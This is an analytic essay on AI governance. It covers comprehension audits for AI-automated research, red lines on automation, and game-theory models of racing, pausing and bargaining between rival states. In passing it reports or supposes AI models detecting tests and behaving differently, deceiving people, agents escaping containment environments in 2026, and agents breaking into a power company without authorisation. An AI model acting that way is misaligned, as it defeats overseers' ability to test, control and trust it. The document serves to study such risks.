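Staff know what the AI changed if they can list the new code, training data and reward rules, and trace each of them to a request. If they find a training run or a dataset that nobody can account for, they have lost track of the changes. The laboratory could check this in its logs, as could an auditor with access to them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents leave more complete records than human researchers do. A rival government might detect a large training run from abroad, but it could not easily tell whether anyone had asked for it.

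Knowing why the changes work takes more expertise, and so does checking that a team knows. A team passes if it can explain what it expected a change to do, which alternatives it rejected and what result would have proved it wrong. It fails if it can only say that the test scores went up. Another expert could tell the difference by questioning the team, and Bodkin and colleagues propose that laboratories do this routinely. In their "comprehension audits", which resemble the oral examination for a doctorate, independent auditors choose a piece of research and spend perhaps ninety minutes questioning the people responsible for it. The team may not use AI to answer, and at least one member must be able to answer adequately on every important aspect. If the team fails, the laboratory has to hold back everything that depends on the work until the team understands it. Nobody has yet tried these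 audits.

Staff could show that they can predict a successor's behaviour by writing down, before they test it, how likely it is to cheat on a task or hide a mistake, for example. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the behaviour occurred, 0 if it did not) and average the results, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, and staff who do no better than that have failed. The standard would have to be stricter for rare behaviours, since always answering zero would score well. Even a foreign inspector who never saw the model's code could check the forecasts, provided that the staff sealed them in advance and somebody else chose the tests. But people can often predict well just by extending a trend, without understanding the model. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently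 in them could also make the staff look better at forecasting than they are.

A laboratory can undo a change only if it knows what to undo. Suppose a laboratory on its tenth model discovers that the third one wrote faulty training data. It has to suspect all seven later models. The laboratory fails a test of reversibility if it cannot restore a sound version within some agreed time, or if its staff can no longer work without the newer models. An inspector could check both by watching a drill. But a drill covers only cases in which people are still in charge, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that nobody could return to a safer configuration after a loss of control.

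Records and drills are easier to inspect than reasons and forecasts, but they reveal less about the danger. A laboratory could log everything and keep a copy of every old model, yet still not know what its next one would do. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Position* that people who supervise AI must be able to check its output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it, and recognise when to stop, and that strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another. A rule about understanding would probably need all four kinds of test.

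### Why choose understanding?

Most proposed red lines describe something an AI does. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems as examples. Once an AI has done such things, people may already have trouble stopping it. A rule about human understanding would apply earlier, while staff still run the project and can slow it down until they catch up.

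The rule would also be more closely tied to the danger of losing control than a limit on speed or capability would be. OpenAI's leaders have suggested capping capability using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, but two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well their makers understood them. The rule would also give laboratories a reason to look for better ways to explain AI-built systems, because those that found them could go faster without breaking it.

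A red line based on human understanding would also treat the two sides alike. A cap on computing power puts a greater burden on the country with more chips, whereas American and Chinese laboratories could both face the same questions about their own work. The laboratory that relied more heavily on AI would probably reach the limit first and feel unfairly treated. But it would be in greater danger of losing control, so it would have its own reason to comply.

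But the rule would not stop a government from dominating others with a superintelligence it understood perfectly. States that mainly fear defeat would also want limits on capability.

### Have laboratories already crossed the line?

Nobody fully understands today's models. Developers train them instead of writing their behaviour in code, and cannot directly see why a model gave a particular answer. A strict rule requiring full understanding would have forbidden the models that laboratories already sell, and governments would ignore it.

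Bodkin and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring less. In their audits, staff need a thorough grasp of the design, the software and the research process, and good familiarity with the results. They do not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour any better than the rest of the industry can. This standard is achievable because researchers have long been able to explain work they did themselves. But it leaves out much of what matters for loss of control, because a team could explain every decision it made and still be unable to say why its model deceives people. The comparison with the rest of the industry is also risky, because if every laboratory understood its models less well, all of them would still pass.

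*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers another answer, that people need not understand every internal computation if they limit what the system can do without further permission. This is how people manage plenty of machinery they do not fully understand. But the limits have to hold, and in the summer of 2026 agents got out of test environments meant to contain them.

I think the more promising reply is to measure change.

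An auditor could ask whether staff understand the newest model less well than they understood the one before. This would not require agreement on how much understanding is enough. There are signs that understanding is declining. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, and cite OpenAI's own report on GPT-6 Astra. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known online as roon, who recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

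Bodkin and colleagues also checked more than 2,000 open-source AI code repositories for a decline, comparing early 2024 with the months up to June 2026. Where they detected no use of AI, someone other than the author still reviewed about 80 per cent of changes, roughly the same share as before. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46 per cent of the earlier rate, and to 36 per cent where there were signs of AI use. Counting approvals alone would not have revealed this drop. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have been giving as much attention as before overall, but less to each line. Comments are a crude sign of understanding, and open-source projects differ from leading laboratories, but the laboratories could collect the same figures about themselves.

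A relative test needs a fixed starting point. If the rule tolerated a 5 per cent fall in understanding with each generation, staff could lose 40 per cent over ten generations without breaking it. But a fixed starting point would give laboratories a reason to do badly in the first audit, so that later results looked better. Maintaining the same level of understanding might not be enough either, because mistakes with a more capable model can do more harm. Chan, Padarath and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight a project needs and how much it gets. This gap could grow even in a laboratory whose staff understood each model equally well.

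### Drawing a line across a gradual decline

Understanding fades gradually, as staff read less code or experienced people leave, so any particular cut-off may look arbitrary. Lin and colleagues reply that oversight often fails suddenly. While everything is going well, AI makes up for what people have forgotten, and nobody notices a problem. Then something goes wrong, and the staff cannot work out which assumption failed. This is plausible, but Lin and colleagues do not measure where the threshold lies, and a laboratory that discovered its threshold this way would already be in an emergency.

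An arbitrary line can still be useful. Countries set speed limits even though driving does not become dangerous at one exact speed. A line's usefulness depends more on whether both sides can measure where they are relative to it, and how often they will get it wrong.

Suppose auditors examine 17 randomly chosen pieces of a laboratory's work each quarter. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if staff would fail on 25 per cent of their work, the auditors have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. But one failure would be a poor red line, because a laboratory that would fail on only 5 per cent of its work would cross it in more than half of all quarters. If the line were three failures, the laboratory with the 25 per cent failure rate would cross it in about 84 per cent of quarters, and the one with the 5 per cent rate would cross it in about 5 per cent, or once every five years.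 That might be tolerable if the penalty were a delayed release, but it would be much harder to accept if the penalty were an attack on a data centre.

### Explanations written by AI

Staff who no longer read the work can ask an AI to explain it, and may then feel that they understand it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and said his colleagues increasingly depended on the models even to perceive the world. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, and on average did not make them significantly faster.

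People can rely on a machine's help and still understand their work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues compare AI with higher-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software without writing the machine's basic instructions themselves. Programmers rarely read those instructions, yet few people would say they have lost control of their programs. But the software that translates their code follows fixed rules and seldom makes mistakes, whereas an AI can give a fluent explanation that is wrong.

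Lin and colleagues suggest that a person who can read an explanation but could not work out the reasoning alone does not understand it well enough to supervise. The ban on AI answers in comprehension audits is one way to test for this. Auditors could also give staff a mix of correct and subtly altered explanations. If staff accepted both equally readily, that would show the explanations had not taught them much.

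### Who would admit to failing?

A developer that admits it no longer understands its work may have to stop, so it has a strong incentive to claim that it does. The audits are designed to discourage this. Staff get little notice, so they have less time to cram. They must say if they learned something only after finishing the work, and auditors can fail a team for rehearsed answers. Individuals face no punishment for a poor result, which makes honesty easier. The audits also take a modest amount of time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's.

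Finding independent auditors would be harder. Few people have the expertise, and those who do may depend on the laboratories for income or access. A government could partly solve this by requiring audits and choosing the auditors itself. But a government that wanted the project to continue might prefer auditors who were easy to satisfy.

The problem is worse between rivals, because a team shows that it understands its work by explaining it. A Chinese auditor who questioned an American team about its design choices would learn much of what China would need to copy them. Even METR, an invited American inspector, could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic. Outsiders may also have less information in future. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave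 a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves.

The Beijing scientists wanted to require developers to prove that they would not cross a red line. This works well when a regulator can inspect a laboratory and order it to stop. But if hostile governments applied the same rule to each other, either could declare itself unconvinced, and the other could answer only by revealing its secrets.

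Understanding therefore seems better suited to rules that each government imposes on its own laboratories than to threats between governments. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured more transparency. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring regular reports on automated research, placing auditors inside some companies, and clarifying whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up such research. To deter a rival, a government would need to name something that its spies or inspectors could detect, such as the amount of computing power running AI researchers. It could set a lower limit on computing power for laboratories that refused to show how well they understood their own work.

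## Does a danger to both sides remove the incentive to race?

A government that limits its own laboratories will still worry that its rival has not done the same. If it expects to lose by holding back, it probably won't hold back for long. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In most of its models of AI races, a danger to both sides can give them reason to hold back together, but each side still has reason to race if it expects the other to.

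### How danger changes the game

In the simplest models, two governments each choose to race or hold back. Each pair of choices gives each government a payoff, a number for how good that government considers the result. A choice is dominant if it is best whatever the other side does. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

People who think the race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates their view with payoffs before rejecting it. Each state gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then the dominant strategy, because it earns a state 1 point more than holding back if its rival holds back, and 2 more if its rival races. So both race and get 2 points each, although both would prefer 3.

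*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, adds the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing to the rival is worth −1, and a loss of control is worth −10 to both. A state that races alone always wins, and two racing states have equal chances. The payoffs then depend on how likely the winner is to lose control:

| What a state and its rival do | 5 per cent risk | 20 per cent risk |
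|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| The state races alone | 0.45 | −1.2 |
| Both race | −0.5 | −2 |
| The state holds back alone | −1.45 | −2.8 |

At 5 per cent this is still a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent a state does better by holding back if its rival does (0 against −1.2), so joint restraint is an equilibrium. But if the rival races, the state does better by racing too (−2 against −2.8). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, but who will each settle for a rabbit if they expect the other to leave.

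The switch comes at a risk of one in eleven, as it did for a lone builder. The post correctly points out that the switch does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. But the worse losing would be, the more a state needs to trust its rival to hold back. With a 20 per cent risk and the payoffs above, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 40 per cent likely to do the same. If losing were three times as bad, it would need to think this at least 57 per cent likely.

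### Skimping on safety

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

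Capability varies randomly between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters a lot and skimping on safety gains a team little. Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anybody is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and a win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

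*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Halving the enmity removes the risk. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk would be 80 per cent. So teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still choose to run a large risk of one.

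In the model, the risk increases when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, it rises from 50 to 67 per cent if they learn their own capabilities, and it is also 67 per cent if they learn each other's. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Inspections meant to calm a race could therefore make it more dangerous, because inspectors who confirm that a rival has stopped may also reveal how close it had come. But the model covers only what teams know about capability, and knowing that a rival is keeping an agreement might well reduce the danger.

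In this model, the winner loses no more than its prize in a disaster. The model therefore cannot represent a loss of control many times worse than victory is good, which is what people who want a shared red line usually have in mind.

### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the more a government believes the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, the more it should fear losing control of the system. A government would race only if it held that belief. But a system able to defeat every other army would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped. And the advantage would be decisive only if progress were too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system.

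This argument is convincing about how bad a loss of control would be but less so about how likely it is, because a government could expect very fast progress and still think its engineers would cope. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the overall likelihood. They also include two other dangers, a war started by a rival trying to stop the project and a concentration of power that would end democracy at home. Their trust dilemma depends on all three dangers, so it does not show that the fear of losing control would be enough by itself to remove the incentive to race.

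In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two figures, which would not fit their argument.) A state should then hold back if it sees a chance of about 11 per cent or more that its rival will too. If joint restraint were worth only 3, that threshold would rise to 50 per cent. Classifying the race as a trust dilemma is therefore little help in judging how hard it will be to establish trust.

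### When the rival is already racing

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND worked out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries each develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one that gives less priority to limiting risks. The baseline pace is closer to a red line on full automation than a complete halt would be, because both countries keep building AI.

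The first country to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the danger. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than *c*, and joint restraint becomes an equilibrium once *c* is larger. If *A* − *B* is 8 and *x* is 0.25, the threshold is *c* = 2.

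A race between the two countries also remains an equilibrium, however large *c* becomes. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the whole of *c*, so the other cannot reduce the harm by holding back. That may be too pessimistic. If each of two automated projects had an independent 15 per cent chance of escaping control, running both instead of one would raise the risk to the world from 15 to 28 per cent. A government that held back would then be safer even if its rival accelerated. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries caused more danger than one.

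They also let the game run for many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. Both countries hold back until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. With the numbers above and a *c* of 1, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, each round without AGI also gives each country 1 for joint restraint and 0.5 for a race, while a country that accelerates alone gets 1.5. By their formula, restraint then lasts as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below one half. Above that, the threat of a future race no longer deters them, because there will probably be no future rounds. These payoffs are invented, but the pattern is worrying for a red line on automated research, since governments would be most tempted to cross it just when the research seemed close to succeeding.

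Another RAND author, Root (2026), reaches a similar conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, but starts from a more pessimistic model. In the first game, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Adding the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes existential risks that build up over time.

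### A model with a cost for losing control

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of when the danger is large enough to remove the incentive to race. It models two states that each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence. A state that pauses has a safety level *s* of 1, meaning no risk. A state that races has an *s* of 0.85, meaning a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure in light of surveys in which many AI researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome at 10 per cent or more.

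A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the winner takes everything. A loss of control is worth −*C* to both states, and *C* can be arbitrarily large. If *W* and *C* are both 1, losing control is as much worse than defeat as defeat is worse than victory.

The stronger state leads by a capability gap, Δ. If both states make the same choice, its chance of winning is

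*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The term σ stands for technological uncertainty. When σ is small, even a slight lead nearly guarantees victory. When it is large, the race is closer to a lottery. Two equal states have a *P* of one half.

A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost in speed,

*B* = (1 − *s*)/σ,

which raises its chance of winning to *P*/(*P* + (1 − *P*)e^(−*B*)). So the more risk a state accepts, the faster it goes.

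Roussel and colleagues then work out two thresholds for *C*. In both, *P* is the chance that the state in question would win if the two made the same choice. A state will pause when its rival pauses if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

It will pause even when its rival races if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

These thresholds produce four outcomes. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", they either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Subversion", the stronger state pauses while the weaker one races in the hope of overtaking it.

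### What the model implies for two equal rivals

The following figures are calculations from the model, not forecasts. For two equal states, a *W* of 1, a σ of 0.2 and an *s* of 0.85 give a *B* of 0.75. If *C* is below about 0.76, both states race. If *C* is between 0.76 and 2.16, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Above 2.16, each pauses whatever the other does.

At a *C* of 1, for example, each state gets 0.50 if both pause. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent but gets only 0.48, because of the danger. If both race, each gets 0.28, and a state that pauses alone gets 0.22. A government should therefore pause only if it is about 70 per cent confident that its rival will. At a *C* of 1.5 it needs to be 30 per cent confident, and at a *C* of 2 only 6 per cent.

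So the fear of losing control can partly replace trust. A *C* of 2.16 is also not very high. A leader who thought the gap in value between defeat and human extinction was ten times the gap between victory and defeat would have a *C* of 10, and in this example would pause regardless of what the rival was doing.

The thresholds move a good deal when the other assumptions change:

| Two equal rivals | Both race if *C* is below | Each pauses alone if *C* is above |
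|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Less uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner (*W* = 0.7) | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| More risk and more speed (*s* = 0.70, *B* = 1.5) | 0.29 | 3.06 |
| More risk but no more speed (*s* = 0.70, *B* = 0.75) | never | 0.30 |

For values between the two figures in each row, restraint depends on trust. Restraint is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage, but harder when there is less uncertainty, because a racing state can then be surer that its shortcuts will bring victory.

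The last two rows bear most directly on human oversight. Suppose laboratories gain speed but understand their systems less well, and the chance of catastrophe in a race doubles from 15 to 30 per cent. A *C* of only 0.29 is then enough to make joint restraint stable. But a racing state now has an 82 per cent chance of beating a pausing one, so a government needs a *C* above 3.06 before it will pause alone. The greater danger therefore makes an agreement more attractive, but also makes each side more afraid of being the only one to keep it.

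If the extra risk brings no extra speed, the danger almost removes the incentive to race. In that case, joint restraint is stable even when *C* is 0, and each state pauses alone once *C* passes 0.30.

AI laboratories probably face both losses of oversight that bring an advantage and losses that don't. A laboratory that drops human review to keep pace with its agents gains a lot of speed. One whose experienced staff leave, or whose newest model is harder to understand than the last, may lose oversight without gaining anything. A government has good reason to correct the second kind of loss whatever its rival does. It can also make the first kind less tempting by finding faster ways to check AI's work, since dropping the checks would then save less time. Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommended directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

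The outcome also changes when one state is ahead. If the stronger state has a 73 per cent chance of winning and everything else keeps its starting value, both states race when *C* is below 0.70. Between 0.70 and 1.57, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 1.57 both pause, and neither needs to trust the other, because the leader would pause whatever the laggard did and the laggard does not want to race alone. It therefore takes a greater danger to persuade the laggard to pause. A leader that wants a shared line may have to offer its rival more than warnings, such as a share in the benefits of AI, which would lower *W*.

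A shared danger therefore changes states' incentives but does not determine whether they race. Roussel and colleagues do not argue that states already fear a loss of control enough to pause. *The Selfish Moratorium*, their summary for general readers, treats that as a separate question, and the paper concludes that competition dominates for now.

### Leaders who would take the gamble

All of this assumes that leaders consider catastrophe worse than defeat, but some may not. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn of such leaders by recalling the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A leader who took the slogan literally would have a negative *C*. Armstrong and colleagues noted that enmity could exceed 1 in this way, but left such cases out of their model.

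A less extreme government could also take the gamble. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one instead, ending in either a loss of control or Chinese domination. A state that cares only about its own survival and thinks these two outcomes equally bad will build, because doing so halves the chance of the worst outcome.

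In this example, the United States would do better to refrain if inspections convinced it that the chance of China building was below 10 per cent. It would also do better to refrain if it thought losing control was more than 2.25 times as bad as domination, assuming that a Chinese project would have the same 10 per cent risk of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb, went much further. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to "run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind".

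Presidents have not always been as cautious as Compton. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. Rendall and colleagues cite the crisis as a case where the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. Kennedy was also trying to reduce the danger, so his estimate does not show that he would have chosen such odds freely. But it does suggest that a 15 per cent risk might not stop a president who thought the alternative was defeat.

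Leaders also have private interests that a national payoff does not include. A reader of the LessWrong post suggests that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might accept a high risk in the hope of living much longer. The post's author doubts that government decision-makers think about this yet, though the heads of AI companies might. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party facing an election may favour a policy that brings quick benefits over one that serves the country better later.

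The slogan is a better argument against pausing alone than against pausing together. A verified joint halt would let both states avoid both catastrophe and defeat, at least while it lasts, and a leader who dreads defeat above everything should value that. This benefit counts for little in Roussel's model because even a joint pause ends with one state safely winning the race. In the starting case, each state that pauses still has a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. A leader with a *C* of 0 would therefore race against a pausing rival to improve those odds. The same leader might favour an agreement that prevented either side from winning outright, or that lasted until they had settled how to share the result.

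### Races that last more than one round

In Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose only once, but real governments can change course at any time, and a pause that makes sense today may not next year. The newest model, in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), tracks a leader and a follower from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Both gain from a joint pause, because it lowers the risk of catastrophe while safety research continues. But each would still like to advance in secret, so the pause needs monitoring, and it can last only while each country gains at least as much from the pause as it loses from the monitoring. Throughout, it is also an equilibrium for both to race.

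Monitoring gets more expensive with time. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even while both sides obey the rules, so a side that cheats can progress faster and faster. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader at the start of the pause, but two years later it would need less than six. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, which leaves the leader so little time to respond that adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the pause from the start.

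The numbers come from an illustrative scenario in which an unrestrained race has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Even with that much danger, the pause ends well before the five years that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed for the United States and China. A pause between more closely matched rivals would be even shorter. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Limiting the growth of computing power during a pause would presumably make it last longer, but both sides would also give up more by pausing.

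Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is more hopeful, arguing that a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement once both sides are sure of each other. The two disagree because the post assumes that a state racing alone runs the full risk of catastrophe, so it would not want to race if the risk were high enough. Under Gan's payoffs, it would still have a reason to cheat. Which view is more accurate depends on whether a government tempted to cheat expects to keep control of what it builds.

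Other simplifications in the model probably make restraint look easier than it would be. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would shrink the range in which a pause makes sense. They also assume that a pause makes the eventual system perfectly safe. *Against racing to AGI* reports the opposing view that researchers must study more capable AI systems to learn how to control them, in which case a pause would improve safety less than it does in the model. On the other hand, the model only lets states choose between a complete pause and an all-out race. Under a red line on automation, they would instead keep developing AI with people in charge of the research, and each state would give up less than in a complete pause.

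Both governments in the models also hold the same view of how bad a loss of control would be. If one put *C* at 3 and the other at 0.5, the first would pause in the starting case and the second would race.

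## How does poor understanding of one's own AI change the bargaining between rivals?

Besides choosing whether to race or hold back, governments can threaten each other, make promises and offer compensation. Most theories of such bargaining assume that each side controls its own weapons, but a government cannot be sure of this if its laboratory no longer understands its own AI.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

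War is expensive, so two states that fight could both have done better by agreeing on the same outcome beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why they so often fail to. He imagined two parties dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is then worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

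Norland and Estmark are two invented rival states. Norland's leading laboratory is about to hand its AI research over to AI agents. Estmark is some months behind, but it could sabotage Norland's data centres. The two states compete for 100 points of world influence, and each now has 50. If Norland goes ahead and Estmark tries to stop it, each has an even chance of ending up with all 100, but each loses 20 points in the conflict, whoever wins. Each can therefore expect only 30 points from fighting, so both would do better to keep their 50.

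Fearon found two main reasons why states miss such deals. The first is private information. If each side secretly believes it is certain to win, each will demand at least 80 points. They could compare what they know, but a state can gain by exaggerating its strength, or by hiding it before an attack. The second is a commitment problem, where both sides know that one of them would have reason to break the deal later.

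The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* that any threat has to come with an assurance. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), he discussed threats that leave something to chance. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take a step that might lead to one by accident, and its opponent may give way to avoid that risk.

Suppose both governments think that Norland's project has a 30 per cent chance of escaping control, which would leave each of them at −100 points. Norland would then expect 40 points from crossing the line unopposed, less than the 50 it already has. Its expected value from fighting also falls, from 30 points to 0, and Estmark's falls from 30 to 15, because the system will run if the sabotage fails. The figures are made up to illustrate the direction of each effect.

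### Assurances about an unpredictable system

Norland tells Estmark that it has no hostile plans. Estmark may believe this and still worry about what Norland's AI will do. Schelling points out that an assurance becomes more believable with each day that the other side stays back and nobody shoots. Norland cannot easily build such a record for its AI, because good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence about a far more capable successor. Rendall and colleagues also note that leading AI systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

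Accidents also make bargaining harder. Schelling describes how states test a rival's commitment with small intrusions and call them unauthorised if they meet resistance. Suppose AI agents from Norland's laboratory break into an Estmark power company, and Norland says nobody told them to. After the July 2026 break-out at OpenAI, this is a plausible excuse. But if Estmark accepts it, Norland can use the same excuse for a deliberate attack. The excuse would be harder to use if everyone knew that Norland understood its agents well.

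Estmark has a similar problem if it uses AI agents for sabotage. It can promise to call off the attack once Norland complies, but the promise is only as reliable as Estmark's control over those agents.

Norland can still make believable promises about what its own people will do. For example, it can promise not to let AI agents start training runs, and allow inspectors to check. Poor understanding of AI therefore gives both governments a reason to negotiate about what laboratories may do instead of how their AI will behave. A red line on automated research suits such negotiations because it forbids an activity.

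### Secrets that would not settle the dispute

Fearon's example of private information is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence, and Russia might have offered more if it had known what Japan knew. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain its plan of attack without spoiling it.

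AI projects have secrets of this kind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that outsiders can estimate the capacity of a data centre from satellite images, but can hardly tell which algorithms run there or how capable the models are. Norland knows these things about its own project, but it does not know whether the successor system will stay under control. Estmark's spies could not find out either, even if they copied every file in the laboratory.

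Even full disclosure might leave the two governments as far apart as before, with one putting the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 40. Fearon holds that fully rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate. He attributes the remaining disagreements to people's limited ability to cope with complex problems. Those limits are severe when leaders have to judge a system that nobody has built yet.

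Norland does have some private evidence of the danger, such as failed safety tests, but it has reason to hide this evidence because it would strengthen Estmark's case. Estmark has reason to exaggerate the danger because it gains if Norland stops. Fearon shows that a statement conveys nothing if it requires no sacrifice and the speaker would have made it even if it were false. In July 1914 Germany's foreign secretary dismissed Russian warnings before they came, predicting "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Norland may dismiss Estmark's warnings in the same way. Estmark would be more convincing if it first stopped automating its own research, since it would be giving something up.

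Shared ignorance can still make a fight less attractive. Fearon argues that when military technology makes total defeat more likely, states that care most about survival may become less willing to go to war. An AI that might escape both sides' control should have a similar effect, but only on governments that expect it to run. If Estmark is certain that its sabotage will work, the danger does not lower its demand of 80 points. If Norland is equally certain that the sabotage will fail, it expects 20 points from a fight. The two demands add up to 100, so neither government gains anything from a deal.

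### Sabotage as self-defence

A threat is easier to believe when the state making it would be better off carrying it out. Suppose that Estmark trusts Norland's government completely and expects to keep its 50 points for as long as Norland controls its AI. If there were no risk of Norland losing control, Estmark would gain nothing by attacking, and Norland would have no reason to believe its threat. With a 30 per cent risk, letting the project continue is worth only 5 points to Estmark. Sabotage with an even chance of restoring the present balance is worth 7.5, even after the damage from the conflict is subtracted. Estmark would therefore have reason to attack even a government it trusts, and Norland can see this.

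Other states, including Norland's allies, can make the same calculation. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. An ally that supplies Norland with chip parts could therefore slow the project without attacking anything. Norland might also take its ally's objections more seriously than Estmark's, because the ally has less to gain if Norland falls behind. But each ally would prefer another country to take the risk of confronting Norland.

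Mistakes also become more likely when more states are willing to act. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several AI developers determines the outcome for everyone. With sabotage, the most nervous government determines it. If five states each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, and they judge independently, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will attack. A laboratory that understands its own work poorly will struggle to prove that the work is harmless.

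### Promises about life after the line

Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem. A rising state can offer its rival generous terms now, but it will have reason to demand more once it is stronger. The declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect its rival ever to attack. *Against racing to AGI* argues that preventive war is particularly plausible when a state developing AGI cannot credibly promise not to use it for domination.

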